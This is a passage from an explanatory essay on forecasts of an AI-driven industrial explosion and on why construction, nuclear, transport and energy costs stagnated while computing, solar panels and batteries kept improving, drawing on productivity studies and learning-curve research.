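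Some of this does not affect Binder's argument. An automated economy doesn't need humanlike hands if engineers can redesign the work for simple grippers, and Brooks expects the successful humanoids of the future to look unlike people. He is also criticising today's training methods, while Binder assumes an AI that can learn whatever people can. But the evidence from remote control is weaker than Binder suggests. Human operators are already as intelligent as AGI would need to be, yet Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who finds that they get almost no sense of touch through present equipment. Holson guesses that the robots they train are accurate only to within one to three centimetres. Surgical robots are far more precise but cost far more than $30,000.

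Better AI alone might therefore leave robot hardware expensive. On Binder's figures, this would slow an industrial explosion but not stop it. Tasks that no robot could do at any price would be a more serious obstacle. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets out a formal case in which one such task keeps human labour necessary. However, Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

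### Raw materials and energy

Minerals matter little in Binder's model because mining is only about 1 percent of output. As good ores run out, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two or three times as much capital per ton. These increases, along with smaller ones for iron and other ores, lower the growth rate from about 79 percent a year to about 77. Manufacturers could also replace copper with aluminium in most electrical uses.

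However, building an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the supply of oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. Before any building delays or consumption, an economy with factories running day and night would take about a year and a half to double on solar power and batteries, compared with less than a year on fossil fuels. The solar estimate allows for only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader that this is not enough. The energy line in the table above is therefore too optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels entirely.

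Other critics appeal to limits that no technology can remove. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that if AI raised annual growth in electricity demand from 3 percent to 15 percent, people would use up all the energy available on Earth, including sunlight and fuel for nuclear fusion, within decades. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that efficiency gains don't help, because people respond to them by using more energy, and concludes that AI cannot cause explosive growth.

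The physical ceiling on energy use is far above current use, however. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), Shulman, an independent researcher who has influenced many AI developers' views of the future, points out that the sunlight reaching Earth carries thousands of times as much energy as people now use. Capturing 5 percent of it would let energy use grow 500 to 1,000 times, which is nine or ten doublings. That would take about half a century at 15 percent growth a year, in line with Nachtrieb and Smith, or about twenty years if energy use doubled every two years. Shulman expects waste heat to be the final limit on Earth. The physical ceiling would therefore end an industrial explosion within decades, but only after the economy had become hundreds of times larger.

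### Demand

A common objection is that nobody would buy so much output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that if the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse and the result would resemble China's ghost cities. It also argues that models of explosive growth are circular, because they leave out the usual decline in how much each extra machine adds to production.

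Binder's calculation largely addresses the objection about diminishing returns. An extra machine adds less output when there aren't enough workers or power to run it, but in an automated economy the robots and power stations multiply along with the machines, and only land and natural resources stay fixed.

The point about consumption is harder to dismiss. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But a tenfold increase is only slightly more than three doublings, and growth after that would depend on people finding new things to want, or on governments and companies building for their own purposes. When a reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day, another replied that an arms race has no natural limit. An arms race could sustain demand for factory output, but it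 would do little to raise living standards.

Binder forecasts physical output rather than GDP, and accepts that cost disease is real. As in the earlier example of software and patient care, factories could multiply their output many times while GDP rose much more slowly. An industrial explosion could therefore be visible in the number of power stations and weapons long before growth statistics fully reflected it.

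### Political refusal

Governments might also block explosive growth by regulating AI. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive, but left open how strictly governments would regulate AI. Input-output tables can't be used to predict this. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

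Binder and Shulman answer that competition would defeat a ban. If one American state kept the robots out, the factories would go to another. If the United States refused and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Shulman suggests that a small country such as the United Arab Emirates might offer itself as a haven, since a government that could multiply its people's income a hundredfold would have a strong reason to issue the permits. This is a reasonable reply to Dourado, whose examples of obstruction come from places where the reward for giving way was much smaller. The simplified model also supports it, because an automated sector can start very small and still overtake the rest of the economy within about a dozen years.

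Permits alone would not be enough for a haven, because Binder's economy contains all 402 industries and a small state would have few of them. It would have to import machine tools, chips and chipmaking equipment from a handful of countries, any of which might refuse to sell. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to some countries. Binder answers that these suppliers would have to keep refusing indefinitely, and also stop everyone else from developing the same technology, while the rewards for selling grew.

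## How far transport, energy and construction slowed

The argument from stagnation rests on the premise that physical technology advanced more slowly in rich countries after about 1970. The construction figures look implausibly bad, so economists have examined them most closely. Hardly anyone disputes the trends in transport and energy, but some of the usual measures are poor guides to progress.

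### What a builder produces

Goolsbee and Syverson found in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2022) that output per American construction worker fell 40 percent between 1970 and 2020. They divided the inflation-adjusted value that builders add to their materials by the number of full-time-equivalent workers. This measure grew faster in construction than in the rest of the economy during the 1950s and much of the 1960s. It then fell by about 1 percent a year, and by 2020 it was below its 1950 level. Yeh (2025), in *Five Decades of Decline*, puts the fall since 1970 at more than 30 percent, while productivity in the whole economy doubled. Builders did not lack equipment, since their capital grew slightly faster than the country's.

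Almost all of the measured fall in construction productivity depends on the choice of price index. In current dollars, construction has stayed fairly steady at about 4 percent of GDP. To turn dollars into quantities of building, statisticians divide by an index of construction prices. From 1950 to 1969, construction prices and prices in general both rose by about 2.4 percent a year. After 1970, construction prices rose by 5.47 percent a year and prices in general by 3.37 percent. Over fifty years, that gap made building about 2.7 times as expensive relative to everything else. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the general index instead, construction productivity grew nearly as fast as productivity in the whole economy.

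The construction index may still be right, because building may really have become more expensive. But it would be wrong if statisticians missed improvements in houses and counted the higher prices of better houses as inflation. Goolsbee and Syverson looked for other explanations for the rise in prices, but the cost of materials followed general inflation, builders' pay grew only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than other people's, and profit margins hardly moved. So either a building of given quality takes more labour and materials than it used to, or the index overstates how much prices rose.

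Counting houses gives a measure of productivity that doesn't depend on the index. Single-family homebuilders in the United States completed 2.63 houses per worker a year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. The average house also grew, from 1,660 square feet in 1973 to 2,480 in 2020. Measured by floor area, output per worker rose 0.5 percent a year after 1990, a quarter of the rate in the whole economy.

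Construction productivity looks worse in longer data series. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026) finds that homes built per construction worker hardly changed from 1900 to 1940, rose rapidly after the Second World War and fell sharply after 1970. *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity* (NBER, 2025) reports that homebuilders' productivity has fallen back to near its 1930s level, while carmakers' output rose from 4.8 cars per worker in 1939 to about 25 in 2020. However, *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025) points out that the count of construction workers includes people who renovate old homes. Renovation's share of residential construction spending has roughly doubled since 1970, to nearly half, so new homes per worker would have fallen even if everyone had worked as efficiently as before.

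In *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction* (2023), Federal Reserve economists Garcia and Molloy tried to measure the quality improvements that the index misses. They used a builders' cost guide to price the same house in different years. Its cost rose about as fast as the official index, which suggests no error. They then made the deliberately generous assumption that every home built in the 1980s was of low quality and every home built in the 2010s was of high quality. This added 0.6 percentage points a year to the estimated error, and better energy efficiency added another 0.2. A separate statistical test also gave at most 0.8 points. Because the index for single-family houses affects only about half of construction output, they put the error for the whole industry at no more than 0.5 points a year. If the error had been that large every year since 1970, productivity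 would have fallen by about 23 percent instead of 40. Goldman Sachs' *Why has productivity in the US construction industry stagnated?* applies its own corrections and estimates that productivity fell by 0.3 percent a year from 1990 to 2024, compared with 1.0 percent in the official figures.

Potter, an infrastructure researcher at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also compared measures that track individual building tasks. These include a study by Paul Goodrum and co-authors of how long 200 tasks took in 1976 and 1998, and Potter's own study of 40 tasks. The table compares these with the broader measures.

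| Measure of American construction | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Value added per worker, at official construction prices | 1970–2020 | Down about 40 percent |
| Single-family houses completed per worker | Early 1990s to late 2010s | Down 11 percent |
| Floor area of single-family houses per worker | 1990–2020 | Up 0.5 percent a year |
| Hours of labour per 100 square feet of house | 1962 to now | From 85 to 86.5 |
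| Output per hour on 200 tasks (Goodrum) | 1976–1998 | Up 31 percent on average |
| Output per hour on 40 tasks (Potter) | 1954–2003 | No increase on average |

Building a house took 85 hours per 100 square feet in 1962 and takes 86.5 hours today. But today's houses have more bathrooms and insulation and must withstand stronger winds and earthquakes, so comparing hours alone somewhat understates how much builders now get done per hour. The safest reading is that American construction productivity has stayed roughly flat for half a century rather than fallen by 40 percent. That is still a sharp contrast with manufacturing, where output per worker has risen more than ninefold since 1950.

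Apartment construction may be an exception. Nour (2026), in *Fragmentation and Turnover Hold Back Labor Productivity*, reports that productivity in multi-family building rose much as it did in the broader economy. But Goolsbee and Syverson, who counted apartments per worker, found a slight decline.

Construction productivity growth has also been weak in other countries. Output per construction worker fell between 1996 and 2019 in 16 of the 29 countries for which Goolsbee and Syverson had figures. Across all 29, it grew by an average of 0.4 percent a year, compared with 1.6 percent for output per worker in their whole economies. Goldman Sachs finds that the problem is common among advanced economies and worst in the United States.

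### Motorways and metros

Productivity is easier to judge when the product stays much the same, as a mile of motorway does. Brooks and Liscow (2019), in *Infrastructure Costs*, compared each American state's annual spending on the Interstate highways, the national motorway network begun in 1956, with the miles opened. In 2016 dollars, a mile cost about $8 million in the 1960s and about $25 million by 1990. Brooks and Liscow adjusted for population density, steepness, and water and wetland on the route, in case planners had left the hardest stretches until last. With or without the adjustment, roads opened between 1976 and 1981 cost about $8 million more per mile than those opened between 1958 and 1963. Wiebe (2025), in *Infrastructure costs*, reran the analysis and found the results robust.

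In 1956 the federal government expected to spend $192 billion, in 2016 dollars, on the Interstate network and to finish it in 13 years. It spent more than $504 billion and took over forty years. Some of the extra money paid for better roads. *The cost of building highways* (American Economic Association, 2023) explains that later roads had more noise walls, trenches and overpasses, and did less harm to the neighbourhoods they crossed. The rise in costs therefore overstates the loss of efficiency, though nobody has worked out by how much.

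The Transit Costs Project's *What the data is telling us*, updated in February 2026, covers 755 urban rail lines in 60 countries, which cost an average of $252 million per kilometre in 2025 prices. The project's final report, *Understanding Transit Infrastructure Costs in American Cities*, ranks the United States as the sixth most expensive country. This ranking understates how expensive it is to build there, because tunnels are the expensive part of a metro and the United States put only 37 percent of its track in tunnels, compared with more than 65 percent in the five countries above it. Streetsblog's *The U.S. Can Absolutely Afford to Build More Rail* (2020) gives a fairer comparison, of lines that run mostly underground. These cost $354 million per kilometre in the United States and $215 million elsewhere.

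Building transit costs far more in New York than in the rest of the country. The Second Avenue Subway cost $2.5 billion per mile, according to figures Potter quotes, against $327 million for similar tunnelling in Berlin and $243 million in Barcelona. The Transit Costs Project thinks New York could cut its costs to about a tenth by copying cities that build for less.

These costs are inconsistent with a slowdown in all physical technology after 1970. New York was already much more expensive than the rest of the world in the 1930s, while London became so only between the 1970s and the 1990s. Spain, Turkey and South Korea have kept their costs low throughout, and Italy's have fallen. Costs also have no obvious connection with national income. Chinese metros are generally cheap and quick to build, but one recent line in Shanghai cost $604 million per kilometre.

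### Speed

Airliners got faster until the first big jets of the late 1950s, which cruised at about the speed of today's. The main exception was Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner. From the 1970s it flew between London and New York at twice the speed of sound, taking about three and a half hours instead of seven. Only 14 entered airline service. British Airways made the last commercial flight in October 2003, and no airline has carried passengers at supersonic speed since. The end of Concorde more than halved the top speed available to travellers, but so few people had flown on it that the average traveller's speed hardly changed.

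Door-to-door time matters more to passengers than cruising speed. If a 1,000-mile journey takes two hours in the air and three hours getting to, through and away from airports, the average speed is 200 miles an hour. An aircraft that flew twice as fast would save one hour and raise the average to only 250. Security checks have lengthened the time on the ground, and airlines have lengthened scheduled flight times. A flight from New York to Houston was scheduled to take 2 hours 37 minutes in 1973 and is now scheduled to take nearly four hours, partly because airlines add slack so that flights arrive on time.

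The average speed of Americans driving to work rose from roughly 30 miles an hour in 1983 to 35 in 1995, then fell to 32 in 2009, according to federal travel surveys. Speed is a better measure than commuting time, which also rises when people choose to live further from work.

However, far more people now travel at the old top speed. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. Average travel speed across the whole population, including people who once took the bus or stayed at home, would therefore have kept rising long after aeroplanes stopped getting faster.

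### Energy

Energy is central to *Where Is My Flying Car?* by J. Storrs Hall, who has worked on nanotechnology and AI. He estimated that the usable energy available to civilisation had grown by about 7 percent a year for three centuries, and called this the Henry Adams curve, after the American historian. He attributed 3 percentage points of this growth to population, 2 to greater efficiency and 2 to each person using more energy. In the United States, energy use per person stopped growing in the 1970s. It peaked at about 360 million British thermal units in 1979, was still about 350 million in 2000, and has since dropped to about 280 million. If it had grown by 2 percent a year from 1970, it would now be around 940 million.

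Hall regards the difference as a measure of the future that people never got, including flying cars. But people use energy to get other things, and they have learned to get more from each unit of it. Output per American, after inflation, is about two and a half times what it was in 1970. An LED bulb gives as much light as a filament bulb for about a sixth of the electricity. Imports also account for some of the fall, though probably not much. Carbon dioxide emissions are a rough stand-in for energy use, and the US total is only about a tenth higher if it includes emissions from making American imports and excludes those from making exports.

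Hall's partial answer is that efficiency was also improving before 1970, and people used more energy anyway. That pattern changed in the 1970s, when oil prices soared. But the statistics cannot show whether Americans wanted three times as much energy and could not get it, or had enough.

The cost of building nuclear reactors is better evidence, because it measures how hard it became to supply energy in one way. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, in 2010 dollars and without interest. The cheapest American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost about $650 per kilowatt of capacity. Most of those still unfinished in 1979, when the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown, cost between $3,000 and $6,000. French costs rose much less, and South Korean costs roughly halved. Leaving out interest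 favours countries that build slowly, so the American record is even worse than these figures show.

The newest Western reactors have done no better. The two added at Georgia's Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion with interest, or roughly $16,000 per kilowatt, and were finished seven years late. In France, Flamanville 3 took 17 years to reach the grid. China usually builds a reactor in five to seven years for perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt, and has around thirty under construction.

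### Progress that speeds and costs leave out

Travel has become far safer. In 1970, 4.7 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, and in 2023 about 1.3 did. Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated that air passengers worldwide had a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed each time they boarded a plane between 1968 and 1977, and a 1 in 13.7 million chance between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell nearly fortyfold over a period in which aircraft got no faster.

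Planes and cars also became more fuel-efficient. New airliners burned about 40 percent less fuel per passenger-kilometre in 2019 than in 1970, and the average new American car went from 13 miles per gallon in 1975 to 27 in 2023. Domestic air fares in the United States have fallen by roughly half since the late 1970s, after inflation, although airlines now charge separately for bags and meals that used to be included. By these measures, aviation improved about as fast as an ordinary healthy industry, and it looks stagnant mainly when compared with its own first fifty years or with computing.

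China's high-speed railways show that ground transport could still get much faster for ordinary people. The country opened its first 350-kilometre-an-hour line in 2008 and had more than 50,000 kilometres of high-speed track by the end of 2025, well over half the world's total. The trip from Beijing to Shanghai, about 1,300 kilometres, takes under four and a half hours. Also in 2008, Californians voted to borrow money for a high-speed line between San Francisco and Los Angeles, which has not yet carried any passengers. But China has mostly spread technology that others developed. Japan opened its first high-speed line in 1964, and French trains were running at 300 kilometres an hour by 1989.

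Solar panels and batteries are a stronger exception, because the technology itself became much cheaper. A solar panel cost about $100 per watt in the mid-1970s, after inflation, and about 10 cents on the world market by 2025. That thousandfold fall amounts to a halving every five years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years. Lithium-ion battery packs fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. Both are physical goods from the energy industry, which Hall found to be the most stagnant. National differences return at installation, though. Americans pay around three times as much as Australians to have panels put on a roof.

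### Where the slowdown is worldwide

Airliner speed is the clearest case of a whole technology reaching a plateau. The plateau is worldwide because airlines everywhere fly the same few models. Weak construction productivity is nearly as widespread among rich countries, although the steep decline measured in the United States is partly due to the price index and to counting renovators as builders.

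How much construction costs have risen depends mostly on the country. Reactors became cheaper to build in South Korea but several times more expensive in the United States, and a Spanish city can dig a metro for a fraction of what New York pays, using tunnelling machines that anyone can buy. Forecasts of how soon AI will change the physical world therefore have to specify the country. American costs are a poor guide to what AI could do in China or Korea, but they do show how much a country can fail to build even when it already has the technology.

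Falling energy use per person is the weakest of these signs of stagnation, and on its own it would give little reason to think there was any.

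## Why computing improved and infrastructure did not

The gap has four main explanations. Some technologies may be near physical limits, and others may be hard to mass-produce. Regulators and neighbours may have blocked progress, or buyers and investors may have preferred to spend their money elsewhere. All four are probably partly true, but they predict different patterns. A physical limit should stop progress in every country at about the same time, whereas a change in American planning law should not affect South Korea. If the problem is building on site, factory goods should keep getting cheaper even in countries where construction has become very expensive.

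### The limits of physics

For about thirty years, engineers could improve a transistor in almost every respect by making it smaller. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If engineers cut a transistor's dimensions and voltage by 30 percent, about twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each switches about 40 percent faster, and each uses half as much power. A chip of the same size then does nearly three times as much computing on the same electricity. Each transistor is also cheaper, because a slice of silicon costs only a little more to process.

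Few machines gain as much from a change in size as computers do. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, calculate that computing per unit of volume rises with the cube of the factor by which components shrink, so making everything 10 percent smaller gives about 37 percent more. A blast furnace improves by getting bigger, because its capacity depends on its volume and its cost mostly on its surface area, but this raises output per dollar only in proportion to the furnace's width. In practice, doubling a furnace's capacity raises its cost by about 60 percent, so steelmakers get 25 percent more capacity for each dollar. Furnaces also soon become too big to enlarge further. Chips had room to shrink for decades, because the smallest features on Intel's first microprocessor were about 10,000 nanometres wide, roughly 40,000 times the distance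 between neighbouring silicon atoms.

Going faster, by contrast, gets harder the faster a vehicle already goes. The force of the air on a car is

drag = ½ × air density × drag coefficient × frontal area × speed²,

so doubling the speed quadruples the drag. Power is force times speed, so the engine needs eight times as much power to overcome it. A typical saloon needs about 7 kilowatts to push the air aside at 60 miles an hour and about 57 at 120. Over 100 miles, the energy spent on drag rises from 12 kilowatt-hours to 48, and the journey takes 50 minutes instead of 100. Doubling the speed again would take about 460 kilowatts and save only another 25 minutes. (Friction in the tyres costs about the same per mile at any speed, so total energy use rises less steeply than this.)

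Aeroplanes avoid some of the drag by flying high, where the air is thin, but near the speed of sound shock waves form and drag rises sharply. Concorde burned roughly three times as much fuel per seat as a Boeing 747. The cost of the fuel needed to overcome drag is the best explanation for why airliners stopped getting faster everywhere at once. Rules against sonic booms also kept Concorde off most routes over land, but supersonic travel ended even in the Soviet Union, where residents could do little about noise. The Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, stopped carrying passengers in 1978 after only 55 flights. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Tu-144 was unreliable as well as heavy on fuel.

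Physics explains much less about the cost of infrastructure. Nuclear fission works the same way in Georgia as in South Korea, where reactors became cheaper, and air drag is no worse in California than in China. Costs can also fall a long way even when physics limits performance. Commercial solar panels turned perhaps a tenth of sunlight into electricity in the 1970s and turn more than a fifth now. The ceiling for ordinary silicon cells is a little under 30 percent. Efficiency has only about doubled, yet the price per watt has fallen a thousandfold, almost entirely because manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply.

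### How much room computing has left

Computing has physical limits too, and chipmakers have already reached some of them. According to Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, Dennard's rule stopped working around 2006. Smaller transistors leak more current, which wastes energy and causes errors. Chipmakers still name each generation as if transistors had kept shrinking at the old rate, but the transistors on a "2 nanometre" chip are closer to 45 nanometres across.

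*The pace of progress, 4 years later* reports that the densest chips on sale have only about 35 percent more transistors per square millimetre than the best chips of 2020. Under Moore's law, density would have risen more than fivefold in five years. On-chip memory cells did not shrink at all between two recent generations, and the industry has moved one target for smaller wiring on its roadmap from 2028 to 2033. AI chips still became much faster over this period, largely because designers devoted more of each chip to the multiplications that neural networks need and used less precise numbers. Designers can't repeat these changes indefinitely because, for example, each number needs at least one bit.

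Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much more energy-efficient chips could become. It cites a calculation by the research group Epoch AI that chips of the present kind could improve about 200-fold. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat, which sets the ultimate limit for ordinary computing. An arithmetic operation on short numbers erases about ten bits, so a perfect chip could perform about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times as many as today's chips. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* gives an AI-generated estimate that efficiency rose about 2.9-fold in four years. At that rate, the 200-fold gain would take 20 years and the three-million-fold gain 56. Splitting Infinity reviews alternatives such as optical and superconducting computers,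 finds most of them unpromising, and expects chips to stop improving in perhaps 30 years.

Forethought also suggests that better software could make AI training about 10¹² times as efficient, though this figure is much less certain. Forethought starts from the roughly 10²⁴ operations that a brain performs in a lifetime of learning and assumes that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would need 10²⁹ operations to train. Matching the brain would therefore make training 10⁵ times as efficient. Forethought then multiplies this by another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for ways of improving on the brain. If the real training run was a thousand times smaller than assumed, the estimated gain would also be a thousand times smaller, or about a billionfold. Even that is far more than is possible for a car engine, which already turns about a third of its fuel's energy into motion and so could at most triple its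 efficiency.

### Factories and building sites

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time total production to date doubled. This percentage is the learning rate. In symbols,

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b), and learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b).

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 20 percent, or b = 0.32, as a typical learning rate. At that rate, if the hundredth unit costs $1,000, the 200th costs $800, the 400th $640 and the 800th $512.

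If the first unit of something costs $1 million, then at the same learning rate the tenth costs about $480,000 and the millionth about $12,000. A factory that makes small, standard goods may cut its unit costs no more with each doubling of cumulative output than a firm that builds power stations, but it goes through many more doublings. Cumulative world production of solar panels has doubled more than twenty times since the mid-1970s, so the thousandfold fall in their price works out at 25 to 30 percent per doubling, which is a good learning rate but not an extraordinary one.

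Computing also looks less unusual when compared with many other goods. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors. They fitted several formulas to the early years of each series and checked the predictions against later years. Wright's law predicted best, and Moore's law, which assumes a steady percentage fall per year, did almost as well. Costs fell faster in computing, but the shape of the curve was the same. Farmer and Lafond (2015) found a similar pattern in 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* Both collections probably leave out the worst cases. Nagy and colleagues included only products with a comparable unit and at least ten unbroken years of data, which excludes projects such as a metro line that a city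 digs once every twenty years.

The two laws fit about equally well because production usually grows exponentially. If costs fall by 10 percent a year while total production to date grows by 39 percent a year, then b is the ratio of the changes in their natural logarithms, 0.105 ÷ 0.329, or about 0.32, whatever the reason for the fall. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether costs fell because more units were made or would have fallen with time anyway. The Second World War offers a better test, because governments suddenly ordered huge quantities of weapons for reasons unrelated to price. A study of those orders, cited in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020), found that experience and the passage of time each accounted for about half of the fall in costs.

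Singh and colleagues estimated how fast nearly every technology improves. In 30 technologies whose progress others had measured, they found that a technology tends to improve faster when its patents lie on many of the citation chains that link other patents. They then applied this relationship to 1,757 groups of patents, which cover 97 percent of the American patents they examined. By their estimate, the average technology improved by 19 percent a year, and the 20 fastest all involved software.

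| Technology | Estimated improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Client-server network software | 229 percent |
| Integrated circuits | 36.5 percent |
| Combustion engines | 14 percent |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13 percent |
| Electric motors | 9 percent |
| Drugs | 7 percent |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5 percent |
| Sewers and storm drains | 3.4 percent |

The ranking is plausible, but the estimated rates are less reliable. At 14 percent a year, combustion engines would have become about a thousand times better in fifty years, far more than drivers have seen. The method was tested on measured rates of about 3 to 65 percent, and the software estimates are far outside that range. The formula also cannot produce a negative rate, so it cannot show that a technology is getting worse, as American reactors did when their costs rose.

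### Why some products learn faster

McNerney and colleagues offer a simple model of why learning rates differ. In the model, changing one part of a product can affect the cost of others. Engineers pick a part at random, try a new version, and keep it only if the total cost of the affected parts falls. Successful changes become rarer as the product improves, and they become rare much sooner when each change affects several parts. In the simplest version, b equals 1 ÷ d, where d is the number of parts that each change affects, including the changed part itself. If d is 1, cost halves every time the number of attempts doubles. If d is 3, it falls by about 20 percent, and if d is 6, by only 11 percent. The total number of parts makes no difference in the long run, which helps explain how a chip with billions of transistors can improve faster than a pump.

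Basnet and Magee combine this with the effect of size in a model where a technology's rate of improvement is proportional to A ÷ d. A measures how strongly performance responds to a change in size, and is about 3 for chips and at most 1 for engines and furnaces. If d runs from 1 to about 6, the fastest technologies should improve about 18 times as fast as the slowest, close to the 22-fold range that researchers have measured. The match is suggestive, but the upper value of 6 for d is a guess at a reasonable maximum.

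A second obstacle is that some products need a different design for each site, as Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt argue in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020). Their review covered 12 low-carbon technologies, according to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university. Schmidt explained the idea to Roberts with examples in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* Anyone can put a bigger battery of the same voltage in a phone without redesigning the rest, but longer blades might bring down a wind turbine. A solar panel is simple and looks the same in India as in Switzerland, while a nuclear plant is complex, and its engineers may wait years for the next plant to try out an improvement. Schmidt added that a product can be too simple for its makers to learn much. Making a stone axe takes about five steps, whereas making a solar panel takes hundreds, and manufacturers can look for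 savings in each.

Chips, solar panels and batteries are all physical, so the useful distinction is between standard goods that factories make in large numbers and structures that crews assemble on site. Battery packs cost about a tenth of what they did in 2010, although the energy they store per kilogram has risen much less. Rooftop solar combines a factory product with site work. The panels became cheap, but an installed system still costs far more in the United States than in Australia, which suggests that American site work could be cheaper.

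### Planning rules and safety rules

In 1947 the American housebuilder Levitt & Sons bought 1,400 acres of farmland on Long Island and set up a kind of assembly line in which teams of workers moved from house to house, each doing one of 26 steps. By 1948 it was finishing more than 35 houses a day. D'Amico and colleagues, who describe the project, find that between 1935 and 1970 the number of homes built per worker in the United States often grew faster than the number of cars built per worker. Building on site therefore does not by itself prevent rapid progress.

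"Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated? The Role of Land-Use Regulation" argues that land-use rules ended the boom in homebuilding productivity by making construction firms smaller. A zoning board is less likely to approve two hundred houses than ten, so developers propose smaller projects. Firms shrink as well, because a manager who can supervise two sites with a hundred houses each cannot supervise a hundred sites with two houses each. Small firms spend less on developing better methods because they have fewer houses over which to spread the cost. Ordinary red tape that makes an industry expensive to enter usually leaves fewer and larger firms, whereas rules against large projects should leave smaller ones.

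American homebuilders are small. Firms with fewer than five employees employ about 40 percent of workers in single-family homebuilding, compared with 2 percent in manufacturing. In the 1960s the biggest builders worked on sites of more than 5,000 acres. In a sample of about 3,600 sites that developers bought between 2013 and 2018, the largest was 1,049 acres and the median was seven. Land-use court cases also became more common after about 1970, and construction firms began to patent less per employee while manufacturers patented much more.

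Homebuilders with at least 500 employees produce four times as many homes per worker as those with fewer than 20. Part of this gap must be because good firms grow, so D'Amico and colleagues assume that size itself causes only half of it. On that assumption, builders would be about 60 percent more productive if their firms were as large as those in manufacturing. By official figures, construction productivity fell by 40 percent after 1970, so that gain would only return builders to about their 1970 level. Productivity in the whole economy doubled over the same period.

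Comparisons between cities give weaker support. D'Amico and colleagues find that a difference in strictness like the one between Atlanta and San Francisco is associated with only about 5 percent less revenue per construction worker. This may understate the effect, since builders can charge more in expensive cities. But Atlanta has looser rules and plenty of empty land, and its building projects are still about as small as elsewhere. The economists cite this as evidence that scarce land does not keep projects small, but it counts equally against the view that strict local rules do. Construction productivity has also grown slowly in most rich countries, despite their very different planning systems. Land-use rules therefore probably explain a good part of the American decline but less of the slow growth worldwide.

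Nuclear plants are complex structures that crews build on site under unusually strict safety rules. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) studied 107 American plants and estimated a learning rate of minus 115 percent, meaning that costs more than doubled each time total capacity doubled. Costs rose even within each of the four standard designs that utilities had built in quantity, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest.

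Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the cost increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. To look for causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. By 1987 workers installed 40 percent less steel and 50 percent less concrete per hour than in 1976. In interviews, workers reported losing three quarters of their scheduled hours, mainly because tools and materials were missing or other crews were in the way. After 1987 a new design let air cool the reactor without pumps, but it needed a steel shell five times as thick.

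The study attributes about 30 percent of the containment building's rise in cost to safety staff and procedures that directly slowed the work, another 30 percent to changes in design and other research and development, and the remaining 40 percent or so to work that became less efficient. The full effect of regulation was probably larger, because the design changes were partly meant to improve safety and crews had to redo work when requirements changed. These shares also cover only the containment building, which made up just 3 or 4 percent of a plant's cost. Even so, they make it hard to blame safety rules for the whole increase, and the falling cost of South Korean reactors shows that a country can regulate nuclear power without making each plant more expensive than the last.

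Moving work into factories was not enough to make construction fast. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia and the abandoned V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, contractors used large factory-made steel modules for the walls. They still installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assume, partly because workers had to weld, pipe and inspect the modules on site.

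### Money and demand

Research spending does not appear to determine how fast a technology improves. Singh and colleagues find that the number of patents in a field, a rough measure of research effort, explains only about 2 percent of the variation in improvement rates. The test is imperfect because they also estimated the improvement rates from patents. But governments spent heavily on supersonic airliners and nuclear power without making either cheap, which supports the same conclusion.

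Money seems to matter most when it pays for many more units of something that gets cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. In his interview with Roberts, Schmidt credited German and Spanish subsidies with expanding the solar market beyond a small niche, which gave manufacturers the experience they needed to make panels cheaply. American utilities also gained plenty of experience with nuclear reactors, but reactor costs rose.

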